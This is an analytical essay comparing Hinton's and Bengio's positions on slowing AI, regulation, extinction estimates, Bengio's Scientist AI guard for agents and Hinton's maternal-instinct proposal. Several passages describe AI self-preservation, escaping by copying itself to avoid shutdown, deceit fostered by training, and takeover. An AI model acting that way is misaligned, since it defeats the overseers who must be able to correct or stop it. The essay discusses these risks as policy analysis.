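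Huang had told Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." He objected in particular to Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades, which he called "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said you would not get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing.

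Some of Hinton's predictions have been right, contrary to the claim that all of them were wrong. He spent decades expecting neural networks to work while most AI researchers dismissed them, and Nvidia owes much of its fortune to their success. He was also right in 2023 that no pause would happen. But in 2016 he predicted that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years, and he admitted on Newsnight that he was off by a factor of two or perhaps three. He has also underestimated progress. In 2025 he said that ten years earlier he had not believed AI would get this far, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. His errors in both directions make him a poor guide to dates, but they give no particular reason to think the danger is small.

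Huang has a stronger case about the number. Hinton had said much the same on ABC Radio a few days earlier, telling listeners that experts were going on instinct and that the honest range ran from well above 1% to well below 99%. Nobody calculated Hinton's figures, and they refer to different outcomes. In the Tapper interview, according to Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*, the 10% to 20% was the chance that AI eventually takes over, which people might survive. In September he told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" for human extinction, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) noted that he was echoing an Anthropic scientist. Hinton may see little difference between the two outcomes, since he thinks a superintelligence that did not care about people would probably wipe them out.

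The bus comparison survives most of this criticism. Few people would board a bus with even a 1% chance of a fatal crash, so the argument would hold even if the number were ten times too high. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do next. A passenger can refuse to board and wait for another bus, but Hinton thinks that AI will not stop and that people should use it. His position is closer to that of someone already on the bus who wants the driver to slow down.

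Hinton also told the Guardian that a few years ago people had said rogue AI agents that talk to each other were just science fiction, and added, "And it's all happened." This is a fair reply to anyone who said such agents were impossible, but it gives much less support to a 10% chance of extinction, because breaking into one company's systems falls far short of taking over the world.

The two men disagree less about policy than the exchange suggests. In the same interview, Huang said AI labs that lack control of their systems should not release them. Hinton supported a similar rule on the podcast two weeks later, but Huang would apparently let the labs decide whether they have control. Hinton scoffed at the idea that the industry could regulate itself, according to the news-sharing site Drudge Retort's summary of the Guardian interview, *AI Godfather* (2026).

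### Slowing something that will not stop

Within a month, Hinton said that an appeal to slow AI was sensible and that AI would not stop. These statements are compatible because the first is about what companies should do and the second is a forecast, and AI can slow down without stopping. The prohibition he signed is also compatible with the forecast if AI keeps developing but stays short of superintelligence.

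Hinton's reasons for the forecast also count against a slowdown. He said on the podcast that some companies and countries would be willing to slow down and others would not. If only the willing ones do, the most careful companies fall behind the least careful. In 2024 he concluded that slowing down could not be done. By 2026 he was more hopeful, with some reason. A slowdown sets each company back less than a halt, so fewer of them have to be forced into it, and a company with a clear lead can give up a few months and stay ahead. Neither point helps much with a rival that is close behind and refuses to cooperate.

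In November he sounded gloomier about the prospects for regulation. The Guardian published another interview on 3 November, according to Sina's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), and TechRadar reported the next day that he thought it might take a major catastrophe before governments regulated AI properly. He also said that people might have been better off never developing it, much as he had told The New Yorker's Joshua Rothman in 2023. A year earlier, in the ControlAI clip, he had hoped that public knowledge might be enough. Waiting for a catastrophe is a much worse plan, because the catastrophe would have to be bad enough to move governments and still leave people in charge. He would presumably agree, since he had told the Guardian in October that if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance".

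He addressed the race with China most directly in remarks to Channel 4 News later that month. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, writes that he was glad Anthropic warned about the dangers but was not convinced by its argument for carrying on in case China got there first. He asked whether it was better to join a relatively careful company and hope it wins, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". According to Kennedy, he firmly favours slowing down, particularly before AI systems can build their own successors without human help. In 2023 he had used China to explain why a halt in America would not work. He may still have believed that Chinese companies would carry on, but he no longer accepted this as sufficient reason for an American company to do so.

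## How Bengio's path differed

Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI at about the same time as Hinton, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. But he thought it was worth asking for a pause even if the companies would probably refuse, so he signed the pause letter.

### A slim hope

Bengio explained why he signed the pause letter in an April 2023 blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wanted to alert the public that companies were sacrificing caution to move faster, and he thought governments needed time to write rules. He said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, before ChatGPT intensified commercial competition and gave the less cautious companies an advantage.

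Bengio did not expect the letter to persuade them. "Even if the hope is slim," he wrote, it was worth starting a discussion that included society as a whole. His forecast was close to Hinton's, but Hinton concluded that signing was silly, while Bengio thought a letter could do some good without producing a pause. Bengio mainly wanted public debate and regulation, so The Decoder's later judgment that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace doesn't refute him.

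Bengio told people who called the effort futile that the same could be said of fighting climate change, where every step in the right direction still reduces future damage. The comparison is only partly convincing, because cutting a tonne of carbon emissions helps even if other countries do nothing, whereas a lab that pauses alone may hand its lead to a less careful competitor. Bengio's better argument was that many people inside the companies were probably hoping for regulation that would bind their competitors too. Hinton had watched the same race from inside Google and concluded that nobody would stop. Bengio's guess gained some support in September 2026, when Amodei asked for government help with a joint slowdown.

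Bengio was too optimistic about treaties. He wrote in 2023 that the world had succeeded in regulating nuclear weapons after the Second World War and could reach a similar agreement on AI. But in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

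When Bengio signed the pause letter, he was more worried about people using systems like GPT-4 to manipulate politics, and about power collecting in the hands of a few individuals, companies or countries, than about AI takeover. He thought it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk. Hinton did not sign, though within weeks he was warning of a takeover. This contrast makes some sense, because six months is more useful for drafting rules on disinformation than for learning to control a superintelligence.

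His fears soon grew. In July, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match people's broad abilities, a point experts had once placed decades or centuries away. In October he warned in the Journal of Democracy article *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) that superhuman AI might arrive within a few years and that nobody could guarantee control over it. He also kept his earlier concern about power, complaining in an early 2026 interview with Transformer, *The ball is in policymakers’ hands*, that people pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians against their opponents.

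### How much his independence explains

Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and led Mila, a research institute, so he could sign the letter in March 2023 without criticising an employer that was selling AI. Hinton was still at Google, which may be why he did not feel free to sign. His job explains little of their disagreement, though, since he still called a pause unrealistic after he had left.

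Bengio's independence from shareholders had not made him cautious earlier, either. In his letter to researchers, he admits that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning".

Bengio now has an interest of his own in a slowdown. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Bengio says LawZero lacks time and people, and a slowdown would provide the time. This interest can't have motivated his signature in 2023, two years before LawZero existed, but it is a reason to be careful with his assurances that LawZero's method will work.

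### Scientist AI

In his comment on the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, Bengio said that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through faulty goals or misuse. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* also quotes him as wanting the public to have "a much stronger say" in decisions about its future. These demands roughly match the statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition, but "incapable of harming people" is stricter than the statement's "safely and controllably". Almost any system with extensive knowledge of chemistry could help someone do harm, so his standard makes more sense as a research target than as a legal test.

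Bengio has proposed a design called Scientist AI. He thinks the danger comes largely from building systems that pursue goals. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he said almost every entity wants to preserve itself, and an AI system might try to escape if it realised people planned to replace it. If it could copy itself onto many computers, people could not just switch it off.

A Scientist AI would explain and predict without having goals of its own. It would generate competing explanations for observations, estimate how likely each is, and answer questions by weighing them all. Its answers would show uncertainty when the evidence was thin. Developers of today's chatbots train them to imitate human writing and then reward them for responses that people like, which Bengio thinks encourages self-preservation and deceit.

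Bengio also wants to use the system as a guard on AI agents, programs that act on their own. Suppose an agent is about to log in to another company's server. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that logging in would cause harm, and the software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. The guard would need accurate predictions but no goals of its own.

The main objection to Bengio's design is that a system without goals may not stay that way. Customers want agents because agents get work done, and a developer could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. The design would therefore need rules about how people use it. To serve as a guard, the system would also have to understand the plans of agents that might be more capable than it is.

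In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". In October, Bengio wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, although LawZero was still planning to raise billions more.

Scientist AI strengthens the case for delay, because LawZero has to finish it before companies build agents that nobody can control. It might also help with Dean Ball's objection that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building most of one, since researchers could use a predictor without goals to study a dangerous agent before anyone built it. But the Statement on Superintelligence defines its target by ability, whether or not a system has goals. The prohibition would therefore cover a superintelligent Scientist AI, and Bengio would have to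 meet both of the statement's conditions before building one.

### Maternal instincts

Hinton would let AI systems have goals and try to make those goals kind. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep control of much cleverer systems by dominating them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. The baby can't outwit or overpower her, but evolution has made her want to respond when it cries. He proposed that developers build a similar concern for people into AI.

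Hinton's idea of an AI that cares about people made his older request for "benevolent" AI more specific. It also addresses the weakness of an off switch, since a superintelligence could probably remove any restriction people placed on it. Hinton argues that a system that really cared about people would not want to stop caring, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instinct because they don't want their children to die.

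Nobody knows how to build such an instinct, as Hinton admitted at the conference. Evolution produced the human version over millions of years, with the help of hormones. Developers mostly reward good behaviour during training, and a model that had learned to act caring would receive the same rewards as one that cared. Developers would also struggle to tell the two apart in tests, which is the weakness in Hinton's later request for proof of safety before release.

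Making a superintelligence care for people as a mother cares for her baby would create a different problem, because mothers constantly overrule their babies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, rejected Hinton's framing and said she wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Bengio's demand for a stronger public say is also hard to reconcile with Hinton's framing, since a baby has no say in its mother's decisions. Hinton could fairly reply that a caring superintelligence would still be much better than one that doesn't care about people.

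Hinton's proposal needs delay at least as much as Bengio's. Researchers could correct a faulty Scientist AI while agents were still weak enough to control, but they might get no second attempt at a superintelligence that did not care. Even so, Hinton's idea suited someone who expected no restraint, because companies could keep building more capable agents as long as they made them caring. Bengio asks them to build a different kind of system, or at least to let one block their agents' actions, and most would probably need legal pressure to do either.

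### Where they stood in late 2026

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, Bengio called on governments to adopt licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, incident reporting and international agreements. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as safe to deploy. Two weeks later Hinton praised a weaker rule, which would require proof of safety only before release.

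He also said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Taken literally, this goes further than the prohibition both men signed in 2025, since a model far from superintelligent could still hack well enough to shut down a banking system. He was even stricter in his letter to researchers, writing, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." No regulator could apply that as written, because no complex technology has zero risk. Hinton's bus comparison is easier to defend, because readers only have to agree that a 10% risk is far too high.

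Hinton and Bengio disagree more about the companies. Hinton gave Amodei's plan an A. Bengio noted that Amodei and Altman had given the Security Council speeches much like his own, but wrote that the heads of the big labs had not acted like people who believe they have a choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said at the UN, adding that nobody should count on them to do so. He asked researchers who put safety first to leave these companies. That could backfire if the most careful people leave and the work continues without them, and Bengio conceded that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack.

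Bengio is also more critical of fatalism than Hinton. In his letter, he quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, on an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues who accept the race and try to do their own part safely. Hinton had shown some of the same resignation since 2023, and he was still saying in October 2026 that AI would not stop. Bengio told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices. Both men could be right, since people can choose something freely and still be very likely to choose it. But when someone as prominent as Hinton predicts that AI will not stop, he may discourage people from trying to change the outcome.

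Both men compare AI to a car. Okic (2026) reported in *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* that Hinton, speaking in Geneva, granted that missing brakes are trouble on a hill but thought a missing steering wheel was worse. At the UN, Bengio described a car speeding into dense fog with his children and grandson inside. Bengio's image makes the better case for slowing down, because a steering wheel doesn't help much when the driver can't see the road.

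Neither Hinton nor Bengio now accepts competition with China as a sufficient reason for American companies to keep racing. Bengio argues that neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build AI safely. He still wants treaties like those for nuclear weapons, a model Hinton had rejected in July 2025. They came closer on international institutions in October, when both signed the letter calling for a body to oversee containment. Its signatories also want every containment failure to be made public eventually, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

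Hinton and Bengio agree that time is short. In the September paper on AI that automates its own research, they and their co-authors warned that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cited figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If that rise continues, a slowdown agreed in a few years may come too late to give either man's research much time.

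Neither Hinton nor Bengio was confident that governments would act soon enough. Bengio wrote in October that he did not think enough regulation would come in time, even though the companies were asking for it. A month later, Hinton suggested that it might take a catastrophe to make governments act. On 24 November, CBS News quoted Bengio's warning in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.
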